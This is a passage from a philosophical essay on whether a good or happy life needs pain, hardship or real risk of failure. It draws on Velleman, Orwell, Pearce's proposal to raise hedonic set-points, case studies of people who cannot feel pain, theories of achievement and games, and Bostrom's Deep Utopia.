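| Good throughout | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 400 |

If only the totals matter, the first two lives are equally good, and the falling life would be the better one if it ended at 12 instead of 10. Suppose the hardships in the first life contributed to its later success. Someone who believes in redemption will add a bonus, *R*, for this, making the first life worth 250 + *R*. Any positive *R* puts it ahead of the falling life.

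But *R* would have to be more than 150 to overtake the third life, which is as much as sixty years at level 50. Even this assumes that the third life gets no bonus for its own story. It might well deserve one. A life only has to begin worse than it ends in order to rise, and this one improves in every period. The person in it could also work on long projects that build on one another.

A defender of hardship could object that the third life comes out best only because it contains more happiness. If it scored 50 in every period, its total would also be 250, and many people might then prefer the life with the redeemed hardship. Velleman allows that someone could reasonably prefer great joys and sorrows to steady contentment when the totals are equal. But philosophers make the totals equal to isolate the effect of a life's shape. In practice, preventing a hardship usually leaves the person better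 off, so the totals differ.

Velleman would also object to adding *R* to 250. He thinks the value of a whole life and the value of its moments are on separate scales, and that no amount of happiness may be enough to make up for certain turns of plot. This would make the sum meaningless, but it wouldn't show that people need hardship. The turns he thinks happiness can't make up for are turns for the worse, and the third life doesn't have one.

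His description of redemption also suggests that *R* may not be a bonus. When someone learns from a misfortune, he says, the harm it did seems to no longer count. Cancelling a debt is very good for the debtor, but it leaves her no richer than if she had never owed anything. He also points out that if a means added its own value to the value of its end, people ought to pursue their aims by the most roundabout route possible. If redemption only cancels a loss, then a couple who had been happy from their first year together would be missing nothing, because they would have no bad decade to redeem.

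Kauppinen says more explicitly that a life that goes from peak to peak may be boring as a story but is no worse for the person living it, and that other things being equal we are better off without failure and hardship. Yet in his theory, hardship can still make a success worth more. He scores each event by multiplying how far it advances a person's goals, how valuable those goals are, and how much she deserves to succeed through using her abilities. Pain isn't one of the factors, but he discusses two athletes who train equally hard and both win Olympic medals. One loves training and the other would rather be with his family. Kauppinen thinks the reluctant athlete has the better story, because he also had to use his willpower.

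This is a limited point in favour of some unpleasantness. A more demanding event might use just as much of the athlete's ability without making him miss his family. The reasoning also can't easily extend to agony, which tends to leave people unable to use their abilities.

A reader commenting on *Serious Stories* recommends Orson Scott Card's novel *The Worthing Saga*, in which a few people with godlike powers protect everyone else from pain. They decide that a world without pain has no stories, and they stop protecting people. The people they abandoned may make something valuable of their losses. Those people would deserve credit for that, but it wouldn't excuse the guardians for letting the losses happen.

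### Being glad that it happened

People who have suffered terribly sometimes say that they wouldn't undo it. Their view deserves weight because they know what the suffering was like. But an experience can have been bad even if the person who went through it is now glad it happened.

R. Jay Wallace examines this kind of gladness in *The View from Here* (2013). He discusses Derek Parfit's case of a girl who has a child when she is too young to give it a good start in life. Years later she loves the child and can't wish she had waited, because a child born later would have been someone else. Her decision was still bad. Wallace argues that when we affirm the people and projects we love, we are committed to affirming whatever they depended on, which may include terrible things. Someone whose grandparents met as refugees, for example, owes her existence to a war. Wallace finds this disturbing,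 but he doesn't conclude that such things were justified.

People who are glad of the life a misfortune led to would usually have been glad of their life without it too. Imagine a dancer who loses her career through illness, retrains as a nurse and marries a colleague. She says she would not undo the illness, because without it she would never have met her husband. But if she had stayed healthy, she might have married someone else and been equally unwilling to give him up, so her unwillingness doesn't show which life was better. Camil Golub, whose work Masahiro Morioka (2022) discusses in *Philosophy and Meaning in Life Vol.4*, thinks people can affirm their actual lives even while judging that another life would have been better for them, because the experiences and relationships they have had are now part of who they are.

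Morioka distinguishes three things a survivor of a tragedy might affirm. She might affirm that she survived. She might affirm having had the traumatic experiences that followed, if they have lost their power over her and become part of her life. Or she might affirm that the tragedy occurred, perhaps because it showed her how much people cared for her. Only the last means being glad that it happened. Morioka thinks affirming her survival is enough to let someone say yes to having been born, so a survivor can be glad of her whole life while still wishing the tragedy had never happened.

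People who are glad the tragedy happened need not want anyone to go through it again, and Morioka insists that similar events must never be repeated. A woman who says cancer taught her what mattered doesn't hope her daughter will get it. Anyone deciding whether to allow future suffering is in the same position as that mother thinking about her daughter, because nobody has yet built a life around that suffering.

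A misfortune often has other victims as well. If a man's sister dies in a crash, he may eventually come to terms with his own grief. But he could hardly tell his parents that he now affirms the crash, and his sister isn't alive to affirm it. Kauppinen's Joan poses the same problem. Her later work with refugees may redeem the massacre as an event in her life, but it does nothing for the patients who died.

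Some survivors never reach any kind of affirmation. Morioka recalls a young woman whose fiancé died in the Amagasaki train crash of 2005, which killed more than a hundred people. She kept his photograph on her desk and continued going to work, but a year later she took her own life. Psychologists are the ones to judge how often adversity leads to growth, but people destroyed by suffering can't be among those who say they are glad of it.

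### What readers want and what people want

When Velleman calls one life story better than another, he means that it is the story of a better life, whether or not anyone would enjoy hearing it. Readers and the people they read about often want different things. A woman waiting for a biopsy result doesn't want the suspense that readers enjoy. A couple in a bad marriage have to live through every day of the ten years that a reader gets through in an evening. Most readers are ready for the book to end once the danger is over, which may be when the characters can finally enjoy their lives.

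People can judge a real life as an audience would judge a story. Kauppinen describes a psychological study in which most people thought that James Dean, who died in a car crash at 24, was better off than if he had lived several more years and made nothing of note. The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks a liking for neat endings may have misled them, since just before the crash Dean would have had every reason to want ten more mildly pleasant years. Kauppinen suggests that the shorter life could be more meaningful and the longer one still better overall. That seems a sensible compromise, because it gives a fitting end some value without implying that Dean should have preferred to die.

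### Could anyone write a story set in utopia?

Scott Alexander proposes a more careful version of Yudkowsky's premise in his Astral Codex Ten review of *Deep Utopia*. He complains that none of the several short stories Bostrom includes is set in the world the book describes. Alexander thinks being able to write such a story is a fair "Near Mode" test, one that makes people imagine a future in concrete detail instead of approving of it in the abstract. He isn't sure he could pass it himself. He can picture sports, communities and rituals, but not how all the parts of a world without limitations would fit together.

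Alexander's test is easier to pass than Yudkowsky's, because readers only have to recognise the characters' lives as happy and meaningful, and they could do that without finding the plot exciting. A quiet story about friends preparing a festival might pass.

The test is useful because details expose problems that a summary can hide. Alexander finds one in the reassuring claim that "people will still have sport" by considering weightlifting in a world that fully understands genes and training. A computer could tell each athlete exactly how much she would be able to lift in two years' time, so there would be little point in holding the competition. This is a serious fault in the imagined world, but it arises because the result is no longer uncertain, and making the weightlifters suffer would not change that.

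The test is much less reliable for judging a whole future. A medieval monk would have struggled to write a convincing story about a contented software engineer, because he knew nothing about such a life. A writer today may know as little about utopia, or may lack talent. A successful story wouldn't prove much either, since a skilled novelist can make a cruel society look attractive. So when a story set in utopia fails, it makes sense to find out which feature of that world caused the failure, as Alexander does with weightlifting.

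Alexander also comes close to supplying a plot. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia's protections don't apply, so a climber who falls there can really die. Alexander asks what should happen if someone enters a zone, falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue, and whether zones where no rescue will come should be legal. The citizens of a solved world might disagree bitterly about this, and a novelist could write about their argument even if no one in the story fell.

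## Does happiness need pain as a contrast?

George Orwell found that utopias make poor settings decades before Scott Alexander did. His essay now known as "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun" appeared in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the pseudonym John Freeman (1943). He argues that every attempt to describe permanent happiness has failed. H. G. Wells imagined a future without war, dirt or disease. Everyone wants to be rid of those things, but Orwell doubts that anyone wants to live in Wells's world. Jonathan Swift savaged human society in *Gulliver's Travels*, yet Orwell finds the wise horses Swift invented as an ideal dull. Preachers can frighten a congregation with hell, but they fall back on words like "bliss" to describe heaven.

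Orwell's exception is the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The Cratchits are poor, and they are happy because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell finds their happiness convincing because it is incomplete and comes only once a year. He infers that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except as relief from effort or pain. This would explain why pictures of heaven change over time. Poor and overworked people pictured heaven as endless rest and streets of gold. Medieval songs about spring similarly celebrated fresh meat after months of salt pork. Orwell compares utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

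Orwell's evidence is about what writers can put on a page, not what people can feel. Some of it also has another explanation. Readers may find Swift's horses dull because the horses hardly love anyone. They choose their mates on eugenic principles and avoid strong affection. Orwell also didn't think the pleasure of a Christmas goose was a reason to keep poverty. He wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculous leg would be unthinkable, and he thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, with happiness as a by-product.

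### Three ways happiness might depend on contrast

A person can enjoy something without having a concept of enjoyment. So even if someone who had never felt pain couldn't understand what pleasure was, they could still feel it. Similarly, people in an entirely blue world might have no use for the word "blue", but their world would still be blue. People can also learn what pain is without feeling it. As Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015) note in *Case Report*, psychological tests and brain scans suggest that people born unable to feel pain understand the word and can empathise with others who are hurt. And the contrast need not be with pain, just as someone who has felt only warm and hot water can still tell them apart.

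Another version of the argument is that past suffering helps people appreciate good things. Yudkowsky observes in *Serious Stories* that someone who remembers starving will enjoy a loaf of bread more than someone who has only ever known cake. That is surely true of many people, but it doesn't show that enjoyment depends on such memories. A baby laughing at peekaboo isn't comparing the game with anything worse. Bad memories can also spoil later pleasures, as when a woman who nearly drowned can no longer enjoy the sea. Even when past hunger makes bread taste better, we have to weigh the extra pleasure against the hunger, which was probably much more intense and lasted much longer.

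The third version, which has the most research behind it, is that people get used to good things over time, so a pleasure that never stops may fade until they no longer notice it. Relief from a toothache is wonderful for an afternoon, but by the following week most people no longer think about it.

### How far people adapt

After a change for better or worse, people's feelings tend to drift back towards their usual level, or set-point. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. In the strict version of the theory, known as the hedonic treadmill, people always return to the same set-point, however much their circumstances improve.

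Researchers have since abandoned the strict version. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* says David Lykken and Auke Tellegen concluded that adaptation was quick, complete and inevitable. Later studies by Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and others found that happiness is fairly stable but can change a great deal and stay changed. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes Diener's finding that people often don't fully adapt to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. The evidence on marriage is less settled. Diener found that people adapt to it completely, while *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence of lasting change.

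The benefits of good fortune can last too. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference did not appear to shrink over time. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller, which Lindqvist and colleagues take to mean that wealth changes how people judge their lives more than how they feel. A defender of the treadmill could argue that the winners' feelings had adapted while their judgements hadn't, but the money may never have had much effect on their feelings.

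Even if people adapted completely to their circumstances, that would be a poor reason to keep pain. A man rescued from hunger would get used to having bread, as everyone else does, and would have to go hungry again to recover the pleasure. Most people would also still be reasonably content after adapting. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* reports that happiness set-points differ from person to person and that most are above neutral. If happiness were only relief, people who had adapted to their circumstances would feel roughly neutral.

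Getting used to things may be useful, however. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that learn from rewards. Agents whose reward depended partly on their expectations and on comparison with some standard were less happy but learned faster. Perhaps an animal that stayed delighted with its first berry bush would never look for a better one. Yudkowsky guesses that people could enjoy every roast goose as much as the first and still want to find something new, since the pleasure of an old solution and the desire for a better one are separate. The simulations don't settle whether he is right. In any case, disappointment that today was only as good as yesterday is a very mild pain.

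### Moving the whole scale

The British philosopher David Pearce sees adaptation as a reason to change people's brains. He wants to use genetic engineering and other technology to raise their set-points so far that even their worst moments are pleasant, and he calls the resulting system of motivation "gradients of bliss". "No amount of purely environmental improvement can cheat the hedonistic treadmill," he says in Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*. The research on unemployment and disability suggests that he overstates this, but his proposal could work even if surroundings matter more than he thinks.

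The psychologist Daniel Gilbert raised an obvious objection to permanent happiness. Emotion is a compass that tells people what to do, he said, and a compass that is always stuck on north is worthless. Pearce answers him in BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, an essay on the website of his own organisation. The answer has four steps:

1. A feeling guides choice by being better or worse than the feelings that go with the alternatives.
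2. What matters for choice is therefore the difference between two feelings, and not where either of them lies between misery and joy. People with severe depression or chronic pain may spend their whole lives below zero, yet some of their days are less terrible than others and they still try to have more of those. A few people are unusually cheerful all the time, and they too have better and worse days.
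3. So engineers could raise every feeling while keeping the differences between them.
4. They could do this with drugs and gene therapy for people already alive, and by letting parents choose their children's emotional settings.

Hume had a similar idea in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, which Pearce quotes. Hume suggested that hungry or thirsty animals could feel a drop in pleasure instead of pain, and that this would be enough to make them look for food and water.

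Suppose moods now run from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral, and engineers add 20 to all of them.

| Situation | Mood now | Mood after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Touching a hot pan | −8 | +12 |
| Being on bad terms with a friend | −5 | +15 |
| Spending an ordinary evening at home | 0 | +20 |
| Making up with the friend | +6 | +26 |
| Having the best day of the year | +10 | +30 |

Making up is 11 points better than staying on bad terms on both scales. The shift doesn't affect risky choices either. Suppose phoning the friend is equally likely to mend the quarrel (+6) or make it much worse (−8). The average result is −1, which is 4 points better than leaving things as they are (−5). After the shift, the average is +19 and leaving things as they are is worth +15, so phoning is still better by 4 points.

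In an online discussion, Pearce describes an early stage with a range of +10 to +20, half as wide as our present range. If every gap shrank by half, people would still rank their options in the same order, but they might find small differences harder to notice. He also mentions a much later civilisation with a range of +70 to +100. He says he chose a range wider than ours to answer critics who think a blissful world would be monotonous, and that he isn't making a prediction.

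### Why a brain is different from a utility function

Decision theorists describe a rational chooser with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The chooser picks the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Adding 20 to every outcome's number never changes which option that is. Yudkowsky points out that the old and new numbers are mathematically the same utility function, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes mean anything. If people were nothing more than utility functions, the shift made by Pearce's engineers would leave their choices unchanged, but it would not improve anyone's life.

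Decisions that risk death are an important practical exception, because the shift presumably wouldn't make being dead any more pleasant. Suppose an operation would raise a woman's mood for the rest of her life from +2 to +3, but has a one-in-ten chance of killing her. If death counts as 0, the operation is worth 2.7 on average, so she should have it. After a shift of 20 points, the operation would raise her mood from +22 to +23 but be worth only 20.7 on average, so she should refuse. Pearce expects happier people to have a stronger urge for self-preservation, and they might reasonably give up some of the risks that people now take.

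Brains also have separate circuits for reward and for pain, as Yudkowsky notes, so the zero point between them is a real boundary. The pain of touching a hot pan differs in kind, not just in degree, from the disappointment of a dull evening. This is why abolishing pain would be a real improvement for people, and also why it might change how they behave. One reader of *Serious Stories* commented that pain's worst feature is that it's pushy, more than that it hurts. People can learn to sleep in a ship's engine room, but a stubbed toe is hard to ignore. Without pain, a drop in happiness from +20 to +12 would have to be just as hard to ignore, or a cook who touched a hot pan might not move her hand in time. Pearce suggests that machines and implants could eventually do some of the protective work that pain does now.

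Yudkowsky also asks whether, if the worst feelings were removed, any pleasure below some enormous amount would become unbearable instead. He guesses that it wouldn't. Pearce's example of people whose feelings are always below zero seems to support this guess, because their better days are only less bad. If a feeling's quality depended only on its place within a person's own range, someone who had been depressed all her life would be ecstatic on her least bad day.

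### People who feel little or no pain

A few people have lived without bodily pain. Some of them inherited two faulty copies of *SCN9A*, a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to send signals. Without that channel, people feel touch and temperature but not pain, and most have little or no sense of smell. Their condition belongs to a group of nerve disorders that, according to *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain*, affects only a few hundred people worldwide.

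The injuries are often severe. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy whose family discovered his condition when he was 15 months old, after hot liquid burned his face, neck and body without seeming to hurt him. He later bit himself, hit his head and fractured his skull several times. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* reports that accumulated injuries are one reason children who can't feel pain live shorter lives.

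These cases show how much the body depends on pain for protection, but they don't test Pearce's proposal directly, because he wants to replace pain with a milder warning and these children have no replacement. They don't fully test the claim about contrast either, because people with *SCN9A* mutations can still be lonely, frightened or bereaved. They can help to test whether small discomforts become unbearable to someone who has never felt anything worse. Yudkowsky says he has never heard of people without pain finding too little pleasure intolerable.

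Wheeler and colleagues describe a woman who first felt pain as an adult, which makes her case a more direct test. She had broken her pelvis, probably during a painless labour, and walked on it for two months before anyone noticed. Blood from the injury collected and pressed on a nerve, and she began to feel buzzing and electric shocks in her legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis. Six years later she still had these sensations. If the worst thing a person has felt always counts as agony, they should have been close to unbearable. She rated her pain between 0 and 4 out of 10. It was bad enough for her to seek treatment and increasingly limited her life, but she didn't describe it as agony. She is only one patient, and Wheeler and colleagues warn that words for pain may not mean quite the same thing to someone who had never felt it.

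Jo Cameron comes closer to what Pearce has in mind, because she feels very little anxiety as well as very little pain. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her case, without naming her, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*. At 66 she had a thumb operation that is usually very painful afterwards, but she rated her pain at zero and took nothing stronger than paracetamol. She had been having painless injuries all her life. She often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed that anything was wrong, a warning that most people with *SCN9A* mutations don't have. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she had never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Her doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic.

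Cameron has two genetic changes that leave her with less of the enzyme FAAH, which normally breaks down anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average for four people without her condition. One change is a common variant of the *FAAH* gene, and the other is a missing stretch of DNA nearby, in a gene that researchers named *FAAH-OUT*. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, deleted the same stretch from one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells, and the output of *FAAH* fell by about half. Cameron's son has the missing stretch but not the common variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain.

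If happiness depended on having been through a good deal of pain and worry, Cameron would not be happy. She is strong evidence against that version of the contrast claim, though she is only one case. The questionnaires cover symptoms such as worry and low mood, so a score of zero doesn't measure how much she enjoys things. She has also spent her life among people who suffer in the ordinary way, and seeing their suffering could have given her some contrast.

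Pearce points to Cameron as a model for a happier population in an interview with William Joy for *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), which marked thirty years since Pearce's book of the same name. He adds that researchers should study people like her for pitfalls that aren't obvious. Her burns are one such pitfall. In the table above, touching a hot pan moves up to +12 but is still 8 points worse than an ordinary evening. For Cameron, that gap has almost vanished. She reports only a "pleasant glow" when she eats Scotch bonnet chillies, which cause most people a fierce burning sensation. Her biology has raised some of her feelings without preserving the differences between them, which Pearce's scheme depends on. She also often forgets words mid-sentence and where she has put her keys. Habib and colleagues note that lowering FAAH in animals can impair short-term memory too.

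Even the good parts of her condition have been hard to copy. According to Mikaeili and colleagues, companies have spent twenty years developing drugs that block FAAH, and none has reached patients. One drug caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, and researchers later traced the reaction to the drug's effects on something other than FAAH.

### How much happiness people say they want

Even if happiness doesn't need pain, people might not want a life without any sadness. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal levels of several good things. The scale for happiness ran from 0, meaning "only sadness, no happiness ever", to 100, meaning "only happiness, no sadness ever". Fewer than one person in ten chose 100. On average, people wanted about 70 to 80% of the maximum across happiness,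 pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem. A second study in 27 countries, with 5,650 people after exclusions, had similar results.

Culture made a modest difference. Hornsey and colleagues expected lower ideals in places where Buddhism, Confucianism and similar traditions teach that good and bad depend on each other. In the larger study, the ideals people chose in these places averaged about 72 across the five goods, compared with about 78 elsewhere. South Korea had the lowest average, at 64, and Mexico the highest, at 84.

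Most people seem to want some sadness mixed in, which Orwell might have taken as support. But most people also chose less than complete health, and few of them can have thought that illness would improve their lives. They chose an IQ of about 122 on average for themselves, though nobody needs to be less intelligent at times to appreciate being intelligent. People may distrust extremes, or have trouble taking such questions literally.

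Some of them probably meant what they said about sadness, perhaps because they would want to be sad if a friend were in trouble. That is a reason to keep sadness as a fitting response to events, whether or not it makes anyone enjoy the good times more. Pearce says that raising people's set-points wouldn't require them to change their values, relationships or preferences, but anyone who values being sad at the right moments could reasonably doubt that. The survey doesn't support keeping anything worse than sadness, because someone who chooses 80 on this scale isn't asking for depression or agony.

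### Would competition bring pain back?

Evolution could also reverse Pearce's project after it succeeded. Pain evolved because animals that felt it left more offspring, and it could evolve again for the same reason. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason to expect strong evolutionary pressure even in a very advanced future. He is responding to Bostrom, whose solved world he calls "plastic", meaning malleable.

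Evolution requires only that some traits are heritable and affect how fast their owners reproduce. Schwitzgebel thinks most technological utopias would meet these conditions. Once an AI system could copy itself and pass on a stable design, its copies would grow exponentially in number if they appeared faster than they disappeared. Beings that didn't want to reproduce would still have to compete with them for space and energy. Expanding into space wouldn't help for long, because even a civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light can reach only a finite amount of energy in any given time. Anyone who wanted to turn a mountain into sweets would have to compete for it with ten thousand other superintelligences that wanted to use it differently.

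Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that the competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He admits that some futures might have no such competition, but he expects them to be unstable, because a single lineage growing slightly faster than the rest would be enough to start it. If one lineage begins at a millionth the size of the rest of the population and grows 2% a year faster, it will catch up in about 700 years.

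He is arguing against the fear that people in a solved world would have nothing difficult and important to do. If he is right, they would still have plenty to strive for and to lose. He doesn't claim that anyone would have to suffer. Two minds on Pearce's raised scale could compete for the same mountain, and the loser might drop from +25 to +14. But his premises raise a problem for Pearce. If minds that feel agony work harder or avoid danger better than minds that feel only less bliss, their descendants could take over.

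Pearce had already partly answered this. He thinks selection will change direction once parents choose their children's genes, because most will want cheerful, affectionate children. He also says that the happiest people today tend to have the most desires, so raising mood needn't make anyone idle. His answer is plausible for human families, but it doesn't cover AI systems that copy themselves without anyone choosing a cheerful version. Pearce concedes in the interview with Joy that the old genomes will persist and spread indefinitely unless every prospective parent accepts gene editing.

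Another answer is to control reproduction. Pearce expects that people who hardly age will need to plan births very carefully once the Earth is full. A benevolent superintelligence might go further and stop a runaway lineage while it was still small. It would then have to permanently control who could reproduce and what kinds of mind they could create, which would take far more power than curing pain.

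## Does achievement need the chance of real failure?

Schwitzgebel's competing minds would at least have difficult things to do. People in a solved world without such rivals would have to look for difficulty, which most people avoid when they can. But people also choose to run marathons, and finishing one is impressive because running 26 miles is difficult.

### Why difficulty might be valuable

In *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016) summarises the theory from her book *Achievement*. She defines an achievement as a process that leads to a product, though the product needn't be valuable. Being at the top of Everest has no value in itself, yet Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay did something great by getting there. Someone who took a helicopter to the summit would have achieved hardly anything. Bradford thinks the difference is difficulty, which is also why tying shoelaces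 is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most other people. The person must also act competently, because someone who succeeds without understanding what she is doing deserves little credit. Luck doesn't rule out achievement, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as one although it owed a good deal to chance.

People often avoid difficulty, so it is odd that it should make anything better. Bradford explains this with perfectionism, the theory, with roots in Aristotle, that it is good for people to exercise the abilities most characteristic of human beings. Perfectionists usually have reason in mind, but Bradford adds the will, which people use most when they do something hard. An achievement exercises both, and according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks they are worth more together than separately. She also points out that people bake bread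 and brew beer in their free time, even when they could easily buy better. Some may simply enjoy baking, but few would want a machine to do all the hard parts.

The theory may imply that too many things have value. Bradford accepts that washing clothes on a washboard would be an achievement, but says people have more valuable ones to pursue. A harder case is a writer who injects capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, under her skin before starting an essay. The pain makes writing more difficult, so finishing the essay should be a greater achievement. Bradford could reply that the writer has better uses for her willpower, but this concedes that the injection added some value, which most people would deny.

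In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), Sukaina Hirji argues that theories like Bradford's focus too narrowly on the will. Hirji proposes that an achievement is an activity that fully exercises or expresses any of a range of human capacities. If so, the injection probably makes the essay a lesser achievement, since pain gets in the way of thinking.

### Whose failure has to be possible?

Bradford thinks an activity is difficult if it requires intense effort. Effort and the chance of failure often go together, but an activity can require intense effort even when failure is very unlikely. For example, a fit woman who has to dig a long trench by hand, with plenty of time, will be exhausted by the work but is practically certain to finish. She could still fail by giving up, and she needs willpower only because she could, but she can rule out that kind of failure by deciding to carry on.

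Hasko von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, argues that difficulty can't consist only of effort. He plays recreational football and tries as hard as Lionel Messi does, so on Bradford's account his play should be as difficult as Messi's. Messi's years of training don't explain why his play is more difficult, because some mediocre semi-professional has probably trained just as hard. Similarly, officials rank Olympic dives by difficulty, and the harder dives take more skill but not always more effort.

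The violinist Jascha Heifetz could play Paganini's caprices effortlessly. Bradford has to say, surprisingly, that the performance isn't an achievement for Heifetz, though she says it is one in a looser sense, because it would be difficult for other talented violinists. Von Kriegstein replies that Heifetz was the one playing, so if the performance was an achievement at all, it was his. He proposes that one kind of difficulty is a low probability of success, measured for some broad class of people instead of for the performer.

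This proposal connects achievement with failure, but it does not show that achievement needs real risk. An ordinary adult who attempted the caprices would certainly fail, but playing them is still an achievement for Heifetz, who would not. So neither Bradford nor von Kriegstein requires achievers to be in serious danger of failing. The solved world still threatens von Kriegstein's kind of difficulty, because if anyone could have Heifetz's technique installed overnight, the caprices would be easy for everybody, unless most people chose to do without it.

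Even if no single achievement requires a failure, someone who attempts many uncertain projects will almost certainly fail at some of them. A person with an 80% chance of success at each of ten independent projects has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at all of them. With twenty projects, the chance falls to about 1%.

Whether those failures must hurt is a separate question. *The difficulty of living well*, a philosophy thesis, defends failure on the grounds that reflecting on it can teach people how to live. Reflection requires attention and honesty. Pain can make a mistake hard to ignore, but it can also make people avoid thinking about it. Most people who care about a goal are disappointed when they miss it, and we might doubt that someone who felt nothing had really cared. But people also show that they care by what they do. A climber who turns back cheerfully, trains all winter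 and returns in spring plainly wants to reach the top.

### Games as a model for utopia

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of why people make things hard for themselves. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers want the ball to end up in the hole. The easiest way would be to carry it there, but the rules require them to hit it with a club. Golfers accept this inconvenience because without it they couldn't play golf.

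Suits's definition covers more than what people ordinarily call games. Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, prefers the name "artificial projects" and counts Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott's race to the South Pole among them. The definition doesn't require the obstacles to be painful or the players to risk being hurt.

The hero of Suits's book is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in winter because he refuses to work. He defends his way of life by describing a utopia. Machines controlled by thought instantly supply every material good, nobody has psychological troubles, and scientists have answered every question. People have no work to do and no wrongs to put right. The Grasshopper thinks that even art would disappear, because it draws on human frustrations and fears as well as hopes. Only games would be left, so he concludes that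 playing them must be what makes the ideal life worth living.

John Striver and William Seeker are bored citizens. Striver wants to build houses, although he could have one instantly. Seeker wants to do science, so he refuses to look up the answers. Both have chosen a less efficient method for the sake of the activity, so by Suits's definition they are playing games.

But the Grasshopper also has a vision of how his utopia could end. People like Striver and Seeker decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that old scientific problems need solving again. They outlaw the machines, and carpentry and science become necessary once more. This is only a fable, but it shows a real weakness in the proposal, which is that some people want their efforts to be needed, and an obstacle they set up themselves can't satisfy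 that wish.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) explains how people can become absorbed in goals they care about only briefly. In what Nguyen calls achievement play, people try to win because they value winning or what it brings. In striving play, a person temporarily takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. She may not care who wins outside the game, but she has to care while playing, or she won't be absorbed. That would explain why someone might refuse to read a strategy guide that would let her beat her husband every evening, since it would ruin the struggle she was playing for.

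Nguyen's best evidence comes from what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which players contort themselves to keep their hands and feet on coloured spots. The most enjoyable part is when everyone falls over, which is a real failure, but it is only funny if they were trying to stay up.

Failure is rarely that much fun, and a chess player who loses after five hours may be miserable even if she plays for the struggle. But she can still get what she came for when she loses. A surgeon can't, because the patient needs the operation to succeed, whatever the surgeon gets out of attempting it. Games therefore show that people can have difficulty, uncertainty and failure without much suffering, but they don't settle the question for someone who wants to do something that matters beyond the game.

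### Bostrom's answers for people with stricter standards

Bostrom offers a series of answers to that person in *Deep Utopia*. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten arranges them by how strict people are about cheating. At the bottom is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain directly to produce bliss. Technology could add a feeling of profound meaning as well, so nobody would have to feel that life was empty. People who object to wireheading must therefore want something besides the feeling. Alexander goes through what else they might ask for:

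| What people might demand | Bostrom's answer |
|---|---|
| Their happiness should be a response to something | They can study great art and scientific truths, with minds improved for the purpose |
| It shouldn't depend on an endless supply of masterpieces | They can enjoy renewable pleasures, such as the 162,330th cup of tea on a 200th birthday |
| They should have excitement and be able to fail | They can play sports or climb Everest without technological help |
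| They should make a difference to someone | One person can pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest |
| The difference shouldn't rest on a need created to give them a purpose | They can take part in religious rituals or honour their ancestors' wishes |

The third demand is the first to involve possible failure, and the fourth is the first to involve other people's interests. Alexander doubts that Bostrom can satisfy anyone who goes further and insists on making a unique contribution to the lives of many living people. He adds that most people today don't make one either. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks every good life needs such a contribution, but it won't comfort the few who could have made one.

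The pledge is the strangest of these answers and the only one that uses suffering to create a purpose. If Ann pledges to be sad unless Ben climbs Everest, Ben has a purpose, because his climb will spare her real sadness. If she can't make herself sad at will, technology can make her sad. Ann benefits too, because she makes a difference by giving Ben a purpose. Alexander finds the arrangement gimmicky, and most people would probably tell Ann to drop the pledge.

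The arrangement doesn't need sadness, though. Ann could instead pledge to stay merely content unless Ben reaches the summit, and to be delighted if he does. Ben would still affect how she felt. He has a purpose because Ann won't accept the delight from any other source. Without that condition, a machine could cheer her up and Ben wouldn't need to climb.

People already have such wishes without contriving them. A father wants his own daughter to speak at his funeral, even if a stranger would give a better speech. Bostrom's examples of rituals and ancestors rely on the same feature. A robot can't fulfill a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her. Alexander's more natural version of the pledge is a World Cup match, where the supporters care about the result. They will be unhappy if their team loses, but nobody designed the match for that purpose, and the players would still have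 a purpose if the losing team's supporters were only less pleased than the winning team's.

### Would anyone play a solved sport?

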